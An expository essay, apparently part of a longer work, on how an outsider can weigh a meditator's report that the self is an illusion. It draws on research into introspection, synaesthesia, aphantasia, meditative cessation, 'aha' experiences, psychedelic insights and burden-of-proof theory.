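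Similarly, if the therapeutic touch practitioners had scored 280 out of 280, they would have shown that they could detect a hand at 10 centimetres, but they might have been feeling its warmth. Emily Rosa and her colleagues first ran the test on seven untrained people to check that ordinary cues like this weren't getting through. If the taster says that one wine comes from older vines, a tester can check this by giving her many pairs of wines that differ, as far as possible, only in the age of the vines.

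Many people who take DMT, a short-acting hallucinogen, report meeting intelligent beings that seem to exist independently of them. Marko Rodriguez (2007), in *A Methodology for Studying Various Interpretations of the N,N-dimethyltryptamine-Induced Alternate Reality*, proposes applying the same kind of test here by asking the beings for the prime factors of a large number. Such factors are hard to find but easy to check. A computer could multiply two random 20-digit primes and show the user only the product. Nobody can factor a 40-digit number in their head, and someone who guessed a 20-digit prime would hit one of the right ones about once in a billion billion attempts.

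Suppose a user came back with the factors, and did it again with a new number. The first thing to suspect would be a leak in the experiment. If there was no leak, the result would be an extraordinary discovery, because luck and ordinary mental arithmetic could not explain it. It still wouldn't show that the beings exist. The factors follow from the number, so the user's own brain might have worked them out in some way nobody understands. A better test of a source outside the user would be a random number in a sealed envelope in another room, which no calculation could reveal. Even a success with the envelope would show only that the information had reached the user somehow.

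Failing the test would show less than passing it. The beings might be bad at arithmetic or unwilling to help, and a person on a powerful hallucinogen may well forget 20 digits. How much a failure counts depends on what the user said about the beings beforehand. It would count against a report of limitlessly intelligent beings eager to share what they know, but would hardly affect a report of a friendly jester.

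All these tests have the same structure. For each trial, let a be the probability that the claimant passes if the claim is true, and b the probability that they pass if some rival explanation is true. Then n passes multiply the odds in favour of the claim over its rival by (a/b)ⁿ. In the cave, a is 1, and b is 1/2 if Peggy is relying on luck, so 20 passes multiply the odds in her favour by about a million. But if the rival explanation is that she has found a tunnel, b is also 1, and no number of passes changes the odds.

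For the same reason, the meditator's patience cannot support his claim about the self. The yogi also expects a good meditator to be patient, so a and b are always equal. Unless the meditator can name an outcome that he and the yogi would predict differently, his sister has only his report of what he saw.

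## What a first-person report of insight is worth as evidence

The meditator's report could mislead his sister even if he is honest. He may be wrong about what happened in his mind on the retreat, or he may describe it accurately and be wrong to think it taught him anything about the self. So it would help her to know how often people misdescribe their own experiences, and how often a feeling of insight comes with a true belief. Psychologists have studied both questions, though mostly with people who see coloured letters or solve word puzzles.

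### Believing how things seem

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way of using reports that does not require anyone to trust them. He called it heterophenomenology, meaning the study of another person's experience from the outside, and set it out in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). An experimenter who follows it does roughly this:

1. She records what the subject says and does, including any buttons he presses.
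2. She interprets the recording as the statements of someone who means what he says, and asks him to clear up anything ambiguous.
3. She compiles an account of how things seem to him, including how his own mind seems.
4. She accepts that things do seem that way to him, but leaves open whether they are that way.
5. She looks for whatever explains his beliefs, which may not resemble anything he described.

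Dennett compares the researcher to an anthropologist among people who believe in a forest god called Feenoman. The anthropologist can write down everything they say about the god and check the details with them, without deciding whether he exists. On this method, the meditator is the authority on how things seemed to him, but not on whether a self vanished, or even on what was happening in his mind when it seemed to vanish.

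This attitude suits the sister, who can believe everything her brother says about how things seemed and still disagree with him about the self. It is a strange one to take to someone with toothache, though, because seeming to be in pain is hardly different from being in pain.

The epistemologist Alvin Goldman objected that researchers do not stay neutral. His example in *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness* (1997) is blindsight. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet when researchers press them to guess what is there, they do much better than chance. Researchers conclude that these people take in visual information without any visual experience. They can only conclude this if they believe the patients who say they see nothing. Otherwise they would have no reason to favor what the patients say over what their guesses suggest.

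The patients know by introspection what they do or don't experience, and nobody else can use their introspection to find out the same thing. According to a traditional rule, scientific evidence must come from methods that any competent investigator could apply with the same result. Goldman thinks the science of consciousness breaks this rule all the time and that we should give up the rule. A recording of a patient's words is as public as a thermometer reading, but the researcher also relies on the way the patient found out that he saw nothing, and the recording doesn't make that public.

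Dennett answered that good researchers do stay neutral until other evidence supports the report. In blindsight there is such evidence, since patients rarely act on objects in the blind area unless prompted. He and Goldman may disagree less than it appears, because Goldman could accept that such evidence helps and still hold that researchers were right to take the patients seriously before they had it. If they were, the sister can't dismiss her brother's report merely because she can't look into his mind. But Goldman's patients reported only what they experienced, while the meditator also reports what selves are like.

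Some comparisons between people remain impossible whatever researchers decide about introspection. Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, calls a feature of experience non-collatable if nobody has a reasonable way to establish that two people share it, and he argues that all ineffable features are non-collatable. If the meditator and a friend each had an experience they could not describe, no experiment could show that the two experiences were the same. Relations between experiences are easier to compare. Two people may never know whether their reds are alike, but they can both say that orange is closer to red than to green.

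### Mistakes about one's own experience

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people make large mistakes about their current experience, even when they are calm and paying attention. Most people say that they see a wide area in front of them clearly, with some blurring at the edges. They can test this with a playing card, as Dennett also suggested. Staring straight ahead, they hold a card they haven't looked at out to one side at arm's length and move it slowly inwards. Most are surprised that it has to come almost to the centre before they can name it.

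The blind people who detected walls by echo made a similar mistake when they said they felt pressure on their faces. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Michael Gordon (2000) used this case to argue that people can be wrong even about which sense they are using.

Reports also vary with what people expect. In the 1950s, many Americans said that they dreamed mostly in black and white, but people before and since have usually reported colour. Schwitzgebel thinks it unlikely that dreams changed and then changed back. More probably, people described their dreams in terms of the films and television they were watching. The meditator's report may have been shaped in a similar way, since a teacher at the retreat had presumably talked a good deal about the self.

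Schwitzgebel thinks people are unlikely to be mistaken about the main feature of some experiences, such as seeing a bright red wall or having a kidney stone. Mistakes are more common when an experience is faint or unfamiliar, or when people rarely have a practical reason to attend to it. The absence of a sense of self meets all three conditions, so reports of it are less likely to be accurate. Practice could make the meditator better at reporting it, much as people describe their peripheral vision more cautiously after trying the card. But people can see from the card when they are wrong, and it is harder to think of a similar check for the meditator.

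### Checking a report from outside

People with one common form of synaesthesia see or think of a particular colour for each letter of the alphabet. Nobody else can see these colours, so researchers test whether people's reports of them stay the same over time. Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues (1993) asked nine people who experienced colours with words to name the colour of each word on a long list. A year later the nine gave the same answer for 92% of the words. People without synaesthesia, who had to make up the colours, gave the same answer for 38% after only a week.

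The usual test for synaesthesia today comes from David Eagleman and colleagues (2007). A computer shows each letter and digit three times in random order, and the person picks a colour each time. Each colour is a set of three numbers between 0 and 1, for red, green and blue. The score for a letter or digit is the sum of the differences between each pair of choices, and the final score is the average over all letters and digits. Someone who picks pure red (1, 0, 0), then (0.9, 0, 0), then (1, 0.1, 0) for the letter A scores 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4 for that letter. The highest possible score is 6. Eagleman and colleagues count a score below 1 as synaesthesia, and people without it typically score about 2 even if they try to remember their choices.

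Nicolas Rothen and colleagues (2013) improved the test by measuring how different the colours look to the eye. With a cut-off of about 135 on their scale, the test correctly classified 90% of synaesthetes and 94% of other people. This is a good test, but a pass is much better evidence when the person already says they see colours. Suppose 10 people in every 1,000 have coloured letters and all 1,000 take the test. About 9 of the 10 will pass, but so will about 59 of the other 990.

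Even then, the test shows only that a person's choices are stable. Daniel Bor and colleagues (2014) trained ordinary adults for nine weeks to associate 13 letters with colours, and afterwards they showed the usual signs of synaesthesia. Most said they had begun to see the colours. The training may have given them the experience, but learning the pairs would have been enough to pass the test.

Nathan Witthoft and colleagues (2015) examined the colours that 6,588 American synaesthetes associate with letters. For about 6% of them, the colours closely matched a popular set of toy alphabet magnets, which was probably their source. These people are reliable witnesses to their own experience, but nobody would infer from their reports that the letter A really is red.

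The meditator reports that something was missing, so a better comparison may be with people who say they have no mental images (aphantasia). Lachlan Kay and colleagues (2022) tested such reports using the fact that people's pupils shrink slightly when they imagine something bright. This happened in a group of 42 people from the general population, but on average there was no sign of it in 18 people with aphantasia. The pupils of the people with aphantasia shrank normally at real bright shapes, and widened more when they tried to imagine four shapes than one. That widening is a sign of mental effort, which makes it less likely that they were lying or not trying.

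Marcus Wicken and colleagues (2021) studied the same condition by measuring how much people sweated while reading frightening stories in a dark room. The 24 people with ordinary imagery sweated slightly more as the stories went on, while the 22 with aphantasia hardly reacted. Frightening photographs affected both groups in the same way. These differences between groups would not settle whether a particular person has mental images. But these experiments make it hard to believe that people with aphantasia have the same images as everyone else and only describe them differently, as a sceptic could have said before.

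In each case, researchers knew something the body or the hand does when the experience is present. They could do the same for the meditator if they knew how a missing sense of self affects the body.

### Gaps in consciousness

Researchers have looked for such signs in the brain through neurophenomenology, a programme that the biologist Francisco Varela started in the 1990s. They train people to observe and describe how an experience unfolds, then match the descriptions with recordings of their brain activity. Monnier, Adel and Dumas (2025), in *Now is the time*, list more recent uses, such as relating what people notice before an epileptic seizure to activity in their brains. They concede that it is still difficult to show that experience affects the body rather than merely accompanying what the body does.

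Some of the newest studies examine advanced meditators who report moments without any experience, which they call cessations. Consciousness, they say, stops for a few seconds and then returns with a sense of clarity. In *Brain criticality and advanced meditation “cessation” events*, van Lutterveld, Cahaly and colleagues (2026) studied 37 cessations in one man, the meditation teacher Daniel Ingram, who had practised for about 23,000 hours. They recorded electrical activity with 19 scalp electrodes.

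Ingram couldn't press a button while unconscious, so the researchers used the large involuntary blink that came with his cessations to find them in the recordings. He and a co-author marked the blinks separately and chose the same places. In one session he also pressed a button after each of seven cessations, typically 3.6 seconds after the blink began. He graded the clarity of each cessation, and the researchers used only those with the top grade.

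They then measured how strongly the fluctuations in the signal depended on earlier ones. Random noise scores 0.5, and scores near 1 mean that fluctuations have long-lasting effects. The score began to climb about 11 seconds before a cessation, dipped as the cessation started, and stayed high until about 24 seconds afterwards. They found no such turning points in 27 stretches of the same sessions without a cessation. Ingram could hardly have produced this pattern by exaggerating, so something distinctive probably did happen in his brain at the times he reported.

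The recordings are much weaker evidence that Ingram was unconscious. Van Lutterveld and colleagues predicted that the score would rise around cessations because other researchers had found that it rises under anaesthesia. But they cite a review in which psychedelic drugs push the brain in the same direction, and people on those drugs have very vivid experiences. An earlier analysis of the same sessions found that alpha waves weakened and theta waves strengthened before each cessation. This also happens when people doze off, so a very short sleep is an obvious alternative explanation. Ingram is one of the paper's authors, has written a book on meditation and has helped to fund the laboratory. He and his colleagues disclose all this, and he has put similar recordings online for others to examine.

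Other meditators say they can stop all experience at will, for minutes or hours. Yang, Kadambi and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation*, scanned three such men with an estimated 9,000 to more than 35,000 hours of practice. Each did this in three sessions of about 15 minutes, pressing a button as he started and again when he came out. For comparison, each man counted down from 10,000 in fives and silently recalled the events of his week.

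The researchers measured how closely the signals at neighbouring points rose and fell together in each of 498 brain regions. During the gaps, this local coordination was higher in parts of the visual cortex and the brainstem, and lower in the insula, the hippocampus and parts of the frontal cortex. They conclude that consciousness can stop without the general shutdown that usually comes with anaesthesia. This conclusion depends on the men being right that they experienced nothing, just as the usual conclusion about blindsight depends on believing the patients.

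There are reasons to be careful about that. Nobody tested the men's awareness during the sessions. They described on a questionnaire what cessation is typically like for them, and two of them answered it only after data collection ended. Counting and reminiscing are busy tasks, so a man merely sitting quietly with his eyes closed might also have differed from them. In a comparison with a database of earlier brain studies, the pattern most resembled those of attention and visual perception. The researchers reply that local coordination is not awareness, which is true, but one might have expected less resemblance if the men were seeing nothing. In one of the three men, the changes in several deeper regions went the other way.

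The men could also have had experiences they did not remember. Anaesthetists have found that some patients squeeze a hand on request during an operation and later have no memory of it. The hippocampus is important for forming memories, so the lower coordination there is about as consistent with forgetting as with having no experience. An experimenter could help separate these possibilities by asking the meditator to squeeze a hand during the gap, though a lack of response would leave the question open.

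Suppose everybody agreed that the men really had no experience for 15 minutes. The sister would know that her brother might be right about an extraordinary gap in his consciousness, but she still would not know whether he has a self. People who wake from general anesthesia have also had a gap, and they don't usually draw conclusions from it about what they are.

### When other people notice something different

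Jeffery Martin, an American researcher, interviewed about 50 people who said they were in a lasting state in which their ordinary sense of self had weakened or gone. He calls such states "persistent non-symbolic experience". Most of his evidence is what these people told him, but in a few cases he compared it with what others could observe.

One man's father and sister had died within a week, and he was having serious trouble with one of his children. He told Martin over dinner that he felt deeply peaceful, while a colleague of Martin's asked the man's partner about the same matters in another part of the restaurant. She said he was sleeping badly, had little appetite and was unusually tense. Martin also watched private yoga lessons with people who said they had become much more aware of their bodies. When the teacher put her hand on a tight muscle and asked them to relax it, they insisted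 it was already relaxed.

These are anecdotes, and Martin does not say how many people he observed this way without finding a discrepancy. They are more credible because they are awkward for him, as he also runs courses intended to bring people into these states. The grieving man may have been right about his feelings, since a person can feel at peace and still sleep badly, and his partner could not observe whether he felt distress. But when someone says that a tight muscle is relaxed, another person can feel by touch that this is wrong.

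Martin also found that these people were very sure they had reached a truer view of reality. If their certainty came from better self-knowledge in general, we would expect them to be better than most people at noticing a tense shoulder. They seem to have been no better, so the sister has no reason to take her brother's new certainty as a sign that he now observes himself more accurately.

### When an "aha" is right

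Psychologists study a small-scale version of James's noetic quality, the "aha" that people feel when the answer to a puzzle suddenly comes to them.

Carola Salvi and colleagues (2016) ran four experiments, each with 50 to 180 puzzles of one type. In one, people saw three words, such as "crab", "pine" and "sauce", and had to find a fourth that goes with all of them ("apple"). In each experiment, people pressed a button as soon as they had an answer, gave it, and said whether it had come as a sudden insight or by working through the possibilities. According to Scientific American's *Can You Trust a Eureka Moment?*, 38 people did the three-word puzzles, and 94% of their sudden answers were correct, compared with 78% of the others. Otto's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right* gives figures of 78% and 42% for scrambled pictures.

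Sudden answers to the word puzzles were right about 16 times for each time they were wrong, compared with about 3.5 times for answers people had worked out. The odds of being right were therefore about 4.4 times higher for answers that came with an "aha". For the pictures, they were about 4.9 times higher.

Larger samples have confirmed the advantage. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports on about 430 people who solved three types of puzzle in which one answer had to fit several clues. Sudden answers were right more often in each type, by 0.66 to 0.87 standard deviations, which psychologists regard as fairly large. Yet in the hardest type, sudden answers were still wrong most of the time, though they were right twice as often as the others (38% against 19%).

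Salvi and colleagues think sudden answers are correct more often because they arrive complete or not at all, while someone working step by step can run out of time and offer a half-finished guess. With the word puzzles, about a third of the answers in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with a tenth of earlier ones, and most of the late mistakes came from people working step by step. If this explanation is right, insight looks more accurate partly because step-by-step solvers guess when time runs short.

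Another part probably comes from checking the answer. Anyone who thinks of "apple" can see within a second that "crab apple", "pineapple" and "apple sauce" all exist. People may say that an answer came as an insight partly because they have just noticed that it fits.

Wrong answers can also bring a feeling of insight. Webb, Little and Cropper (2016), in *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, recall a 1986 study by Janet Metcalfe, whose participants often felt close to a solution just before offering a plausible wrong one. When Webb and colleagues had people rate the strength of their feelings, correct answers to problems that usually produce insight still came with stronger feelings than incorrect ones. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, researchers deliberately produced false insights. People first saw words on a common theme, then tried to solve anagrams that resembled other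 words on that theme but did not spell them. Many felt an "aha" at the wrong word. These false insights felt weaker than real ones on average, but that doesn't help someone judge a single insight.

### Conviction from an anagram

In these experiments, the "aha" at least concerned the answer people were judging. Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues have tested whether the feeling can spread to something else. In a preregistered experiment, they showed 300 people true and false statements, each with one word scrambled (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2020, *The dark side of Eureka*). People who solved the anagram rated the statement as more likely to be true, even if it was false. The effect was strongest, at 0.63 standard deviations, when they also reported an "aha".

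The same group then used claims that nobody can prove. One claim in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (2022) was "Free will is a powerful illusion", with the last word scrambled as "oinliusl". People had 15 seconds to solve the anagram, then saw the whole sentence and rated its truth from 1 to 12. The researchers recruited two samples of 1,500 people but excluded hundreds, for example because they solved no anagrams or never felt an "aha". Claims that came with an "aha" got an average rating of 7.2 in the first sample and 7.3 in the second, compared with 6.4 and 6.5 for the others.

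This could happen without any error on the participants' part. Someone who already thinks free will is an illusion will probably find the missing word more easily, and so both feel the "aha" and agree with the sentence. A later experiment with 1,564 people makes that explanation less plausible. The researchers randomly assigned people to solve the anagram as part of the claim, or to solve it separately and see the claim ten seconds later. Both groups felt an "aha" on a little over 40% of trials, but the average rating was 6.9 in the first group and 6.0 in the second. A third group, which rated the claims before solving anything, also averaged 6.0. But the second group both saw the claim after a delay and didn't complete it themselves, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

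The change was small, less than one point on a 12-point scale, but the insights came from solving anagrams and were very mild. The philosopher Rob Sips, whom Laukkonen and colleagues quote, had a psychotic episode that began with an "accelerating stream" of insights. They came so fast and from so many directions that he could no longer hold on to his picture of the world.

The result also raises a difficulty for van Inwagen's appeal to an incommunicable insight. If unscrambling a word can make a claim about free will feel slightly truer, the feeling of having seen the truth about free will needs some other support.

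### Why puzzles differ from reality as a whole

Laukkonen and his colleagues think people use the feeling of insight as a shortcut for judging ideas. The mind tests candidate ideas against what a person already knows, mostly outside awareness, and an "aha" marks one that fits. If this is right, the feeling is only as reliable as the knowledge behind it. English speakers know thousands of compound words and have often found out when they were wrong about one, so they are well equipped to test "apple". It's much less clear what they know about reality as a whole, or how they would have found out if they were wrong about it.

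McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026), in *The Aha! Glow*, tested whether the "aha" feeling works less well where there is no single right answer. They first reanalysed the diaries of 45 physicists and 53 professional writers, who had noted their most creative idea every evening for two weeks, rated it from 1 to 7, and rated it again six months later. The writers' average rating of their "aha" ideas fell from 5.1 to 4.6, while the physicists' rose from 4.0 to 4.5. Ratings of ideas without an "aha" rose in both groups.

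This doesn't establish that physicists can find out whether an idea works while writers get carried away. People rated their own ideas both times, the two professions differ in many other ways, and the writers were on average about 15 years older. In a second study, McGuinness and colleagues therefore had the same 100 people both solve 30 word puzzles like the one about "apple" and think of unusual uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. After each answer, they rated the strength of any insight. Two judges who did not see these ratings scored the ideas for creativity.

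The strength of the insight correlated at 0.59 with being right on the puzzles, but at only 0.16 with the judges' scores. It was much more strongly related to how creative people thought their own ideas were. The gap between the two correlations is probably somewhat exaggerated, because people who could not solve a puzzle had to type a guess, and hardly anybody feels an insight when guessing. Judges' opinions about uses for a brick are also a less exact standard than a list of right answers. The feeling was still some guide to the quality of an idea, but people treated it as a much better guide than it was.

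A claim about the ultimate nature of reality is even less like the word puzzles than the brick task is. Judges can at least rate answers to the brick task, and an inventor can build an invention and see whether it is useful. McGuinness and colleagues suggest that the excess confidence may be useful because it keeps people working on an idea that nobody can yet confirm. In both of their studies, people who had stronger insights also felt more inspired. The same could be true of the meditator, which would explain why his insight has done him good but would not make the insight more likely to be correct.

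### Insight under psychedelics

Psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin and LSD give many people a feeling of insight far stronger than any puzzle does. In *An Integrated Theory of False Insights and Beliefs under Psychedelics*, McGovern and colleagues (2024) proposed a theory of how these feelings of insight can mislead people. They think the drugs loosen the beliefs that people normally use to interpret what they perceive, so that new ideas occur to them more often and with greater force, whether or not the ideas are true.

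An invented example shows how insights can become more frequent but less reliable. Suppose that 20 out of 100 true ideas normally bring a strong "aha", but only 2 out of 100 false ones do. An "aha" then multiplies the odds that an idea is true by 10. Now suppose that a drug raises these numbers to 60 and 40. The person has an "aha" about three times as many true ideas, but each "aha" multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

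McGovern and colleagues combined findings from anagrams, false memories and brain research, but did not test whether the insights people had on the drugs were true. Such a test is possible when the insight is about the person's own past. *Towards psychedelic apprenticeship* gives the example of a woman with a scar on her hand who comes to feel during a session that her mother, now dead, burned her with a cigarette when she was a baby. A medical record or an older relative might settle whether this happened. It would be dangerous for her therapist to tell her that everything she sees will be true.

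We have some reason to doubt memories like hers. *Psychedelics and autobiographical memory*, a 2025 review, describes work by Manoj Doss and colleagues in which the drugs seem to make things feel familiar, a feeling people may later attach to something merely similar. Researchers have known since the early studies of LSD that people on it "remember" their own births and even past lives.

Some researchers prefer not to ask whether such insights are true. *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain* (2019), which introduced the idea that psychedelics relax people's beliefs, suggests accepting them as "psychologically real" because they fill a gap in the person's understanding. The paper describes magical and delusional beliefs the same way. This may be good advice for a therapist, but it gives an outsider no reason to believe the insight.

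The drugs can also shift beliefs about the universe in a fairly consistent direction. *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* reports that people moved away from the view that everything is physical and became more confident, for instance, that consciousness is everywhere. In a study that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, the proportion who believed in an ultimate reality, a higher power or a god rose from 29% to 59%. The shared direction doesn't show that people had seen something, because a drug that biased them would also move them the same way, just as the anagrams raised people's ratings whatever the sentence was about.

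Some insights are true. *How do psychedelics impact people with a history of non-affective psychosis?* (2025) describes six people who realized, on a psychedelic, that their voices or delusions were not real. One of them took DMT during a psychotic episode and became convinced that he should see a doctor. He did, and recovered with medication. Other people could tell from what happened next that he was right. But if he had become just as convinced that his doctor was poisoning him, he could not have told from the feeling that he was wrong.

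### Whether a cause in the brain discredits an experience

A feeling of insight that comes from a drug, a seizure or a tired brain may still reveal something. Bertrand Russell suggested otherwise when he joked that he could see no difference between someone who eats little and sees heaven and someone who drinks much and sees snakes. C. D. Broad replied that a person might need to be slightly "cracked" to glimpse another world.

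William James used the term "medical materialism" for dismissing an experience by pointing to its bodily cause, as when someone explains away St Paul's vision on the road to Damascus as an epileptic fit. James pointed out that every state of mind has some bodily cause, including a doctor's belief in medical materialism. If a bodily cause were enough to discredit a belief, every belief would be discredited.

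The medical explanations are also often weaker than they sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that only 1 or 2% of people with temporal lobe epilepsy have ecstatic seizures. These experiences usually last a few seconds, and fear is much more common than ecstasy. A study of medieval Christian mystics found no signs of major mental illness. Defenders add that a complete account of the brain during a vision of God would not rule God out, just as describing what the visual cortex does when someone sees a tree is not evidence against the tree's existence. God, if he exists, could act on the brain directly, without a sense organ.

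Stace's principle of causal indifference holds that if two experiences are exactly alike to the people who have them, we can't call one genuine and the other not merely because one came from a drug and the other from prayer. A monk therefore can't dismiss a drug user's insight just because a drug caused it. But if some drug insights are false and feel just like the monk's, the way his insight feels cannot show that it is true.

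The defenders are right that having a cause in the brain proves nothing, but their comparison with the tree is incomplete. Someone who sees a tree has that brain activity because the tree is there, and they would stop seeing it if somebody cut it down. The scrambled word made "Free will is a powerful illusion" feel truer by a process that would have worked equally well for "Free will is a powerful reality". So an outsider should ask whether the cause would have produced the same conviction if the claim had been false. If it would have, the conviction is no evidence for the claim, though the claim may still be true.

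This is harder to answer for God than for an anagram, because people disagree about whether God is among the causes. A good natural explanation doesn't exclude him, but as the encyclopedia says, it provides a competitor where there was none before. Believers can then no longer argue that only God could explain their experience, but they can keep any other grounds they had for belief.

The meditator's claim is unusual because a brain-based explanation might seem to support it. Suppose researchers could switch a person's sense of self off and on by quietening a particular brain network. He would expect this result if the self were something the brain makes up, but the result would not by itself show that it is. Disabling the visual cortex would stop a person seeing trees, and the trees would still exist. To conclude from a missing sense of self that there is no self, he needs an argument that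 selves differ from trees in this respect. He may well have one, and if he does, his sister can judge it without going on a retreat.

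## Who has to prove what, and how far a report should move an outsider

Suppose the meditator has no argument and simply repeats that the self is an illusion. His sister doubts it and points out that he has never proved it. He replies that she has never disproved it. Both are right, so it seems to matter a good deal who has the burden of proof.

### Where the burden lies

Richard Whately, later Archbishop of Dublin, brought the idea of a burden of proof from law into the general study of argument in his *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). He thought there was a presumption in favour of established institutions and opinions, so anyone who wanted to change them had to give reasons. In one of his examples, the apostles had the burden of proof when they first preached Christianity, because they were asking people to abandon what they already believed. By Whately's time Christianity was established,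 and he thought the burden had passed to those who denied its divine origin. By the same rule, the meditator has to give reasons at his sister's dinner table, but she would have to give them in a Burmese monastery. The truth about the self is presumably the same in both places, so Whately's rule can keep a debate orderly, but it doesn't settle what she should believe.

Later writers let the burden move during a discussion. Nicholas Rescher, in *Dialectics* (1977), distinguishes two duties. Whoever opens with an assertion keeps the duty to support it to the end, while the duty to answer the latest point passes back and forth. In *A theory of presumption for everyday argumentation*, David Godden and Douglas Walton likewise hold that a presumption shifts the burden only at a particular point in a dialogue and gives way to evidence against it. If the taster has usually been right about wines,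 her host may presume she is right about this one, and a guest who disagrees then has to say why.

The Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin wrote formal rules for such exchanges in 1970. In one of his systems, a speaker asked "why?" about a statement must withdraw it, deny it or support it with further statements. Suppose the sister asks why she should think the self is an illusion, and her brother answers that he saw that it is. If "saw" means he could not have been mistaken, he has assumed what she asked him to support. If he means only that it seemed so to him, she can agree and still ask why things should be as they seemed.

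Walton's *Burden of Proof* connects the burden with three traditional fallacies. One is begging the question, as the meditator does in the first case. Another is the argument from ignorance, which treats the lack of a disproof as a proof, or the lack of a proof as a disproof. The brother commits it if he concludes that he is right because nobody has refuted him. The sister commits it if she concludes that she has a lasting self because he hasn't shown otherwise.

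*Burden of Proof in a Hamblin System* recommends adapting rules about the burden of proof to each kind of procedure, and the law does so in detail. Macagno (2010) cites a section of the California Evidence Code under which a person nobody has heard from in five years is presumed dead. He thinks such presumptions are reasonable when people have to reach a conclusion from incomplete information. Here, the family needs to settle the estate without waiting indefinitely for news.

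Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford (2007) doubt that the burden of proof belongs in ordinary argument. A court has to decide one way or the other, so it needs a threshold and a rule for what happens when nobody reaches it. People discussing a question are often only trying to work out how strongly to believe something, which doesn't require a threshold. The sister can simply think it 10% likely that her brother is right. This seems correct about belief, but she may also have to decide whether to lend him money for another retreat, and then she needs some rule for acting when the evidence is poor.

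### Three rival rules

The simplest rule is that the claimant always bears the burden of proof. Antony Flew defended a version of this rule for religion in *The Presumption of Atheism*, comparing it to the presumption of innocence. He argued that until somebody gives good reasons to believe in God, people should go without the belief, though they need not assert that God does not exist. Under this rule, outsiders don't have to refute every strange idea.

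It is too strict for everyday life, though. People know their own birthdays only because others told them, and they don't ask a friend with a headache for proof. It can also be hard to tell who the claimant is. The meditator asserts that there is no lasting self, but his sister's belief that she has one is also a claim about the world.

The opposite rule is to trust testimony by default, as Swinburne does. Patrizio (2024) opens *Testimonial liberalism and the balance of epistemic goals* with an obvious objection, imagining a man called Fred who believes everything he hears, whatever the source or circumstances. This seems far too risky to justify his beliefs. A defender can reply that a sensible hearer stays alert to reasons for doubt, which Fred ignores.

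That reply works only if the hearer would notice a reason for doubt. When a stranger tells the sister that the station is on the left, she knows that people who live in a town usually know where its station is and rarely lie about it, and that she will find out within five minutes if this one is wrong. She knows nothing comparable about people who describe the nature of the self. So she can reasonably take her brother's word that the retreat was peaceful and that he lost his usual sense of himself for a while, but trust by default does not extend to what he concluded from it.

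Under a third rule, the burden of proof grows with what the claimant asks for. Suppose, for illustration, that if the meditator is right, learning what he learned would be worth 1,000 hours of his sister's time. An attempt that takes c hours is then worth making if its chance of success is greater than c/1,000. Listening to him for an hour needs more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a ten-day retreat at ten hours a day needs more than a 10% chance. Five thousand hours of practice would not be worthwhile even if success were certain, unless she enjoyed the practice or it did her some other good.

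Meditation often does people some other good, so an outsider might sensibly meditate for years without believing any claims about the self. Believing takes no time, and the argument gives her no reason to believe anything more firmly than the evidence supports. Requests for money call for extra caution, because the claimant gains if she agrees. Requests for obedience are the most dangerous, because someone who has handed over her decisions to a teacher may no longer be free to act when she notices a mistake, whereas someone who has only wasted a weekend can stop going.

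A promise of eternal bliss distorts the calculation, because the benefit is so large that even the tiniest chance of it seems worth any sacrifice. Anyone can make that promise, including teachers whose instructions contradict each other. The sister should base the calculation on the benefits she can observe in people who finished the training.

### The mystic as an expert

People already accept many claims on trust from others whose reasons they could not follow. A patient, for example, usually can't read the scan her radiologist describes. In *Mysticism and Social Epistemology*, Kukla and Walmsley treat the mystic as a supposed expert and the outsider as a novice who cannot judge the subject for himself. Kukla argues at length in his book *Ineffability and Philosophy* (2005) that it makes no difference to the novice whether an expert's theory is ineffable or just too difficult for him to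 understand. He admits that accepting the mystic's claim adds little to what the novice believes. Nobody ever tells the novice what the insight is, so he can accept only that the mystic had one and that it was correct.

Herbert Feigl required that any properly equipped person be able, in principle, to test a scientific claim, and he thought that "truths" open only to mystics fail this requirement. Kukla replies that most of modern science also fails it if the requirement means that each person could do the testing alone. He cites a particle physics experiment that had 99 authors and took 280 person-years. Even someone who repeated one small part of it would rely on thousands of earlier results that she had not checked.

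Feigl could require only that someone other than the claimant be able to test the claim. Kukla finds this arbitrary, because he sees no reason why a claim with two possible witnesses should be a candidate for belief when a claim with one is not. He is also puzzled that a test the novice never performs should affect what the novice may believe. But a second witness matters because that person might disagree. Rival physicists would be glad to expose a mistake, so a novice who tests nothing still benefits from their ability to test the claim. If only one person can ever check a claim, her mistakes may go unnoticed, so her word is weaker evidence than a physicist's. It is still evidence, though, and Kukla is right that Feigl cannot dismiss the mystic without examining the particular case.

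Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that novices can use to choose between experts. Kukla considers how each kind could help a mystic.

Novices can sometimes judge an argument without fully understanding it. If one expert has a ready answer to every objection and her opponent does not, she has probably thought about the subject more carefully. Mystics rarely offer arguments, because they report what they saw as an eyewitness would. Philosophers offer many, but a novice who listened to van Inwagen and Lewis would have found them evenly matched.

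Experts can vouch for someone's insight, as a Zen master does by certifying a student, but a novice still has to decide whether to trust the expert. If the master's authority comes from having had the insight, the novice needs a reason to believe the master had it. If it comes from something else, the novice should find out what that is and use that evidence directly.

Agreement among experts is the most disputed evidence. Steven Katz objected that agreement about the ineffable is impossible to establish. If two mystics both say that their experience was ineffable, we learn only that they said the same thing about it. Kukla answers that an ineffable insight can have consequences that people can express. For example, a speaker whose language has no word for "not" may know that the key is in the drawer or the jar, and that it isn't in the drawer. She can't state the second fact, but she can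 say that the key is in the jar. Similarly, mystics may agree on expressible consequences, such as that all things are one and that there is cause for joy. Kukla thinks that if mystics everywhere had independently drawn the same consequences, one natural explanation would be that they had all had the same insight.

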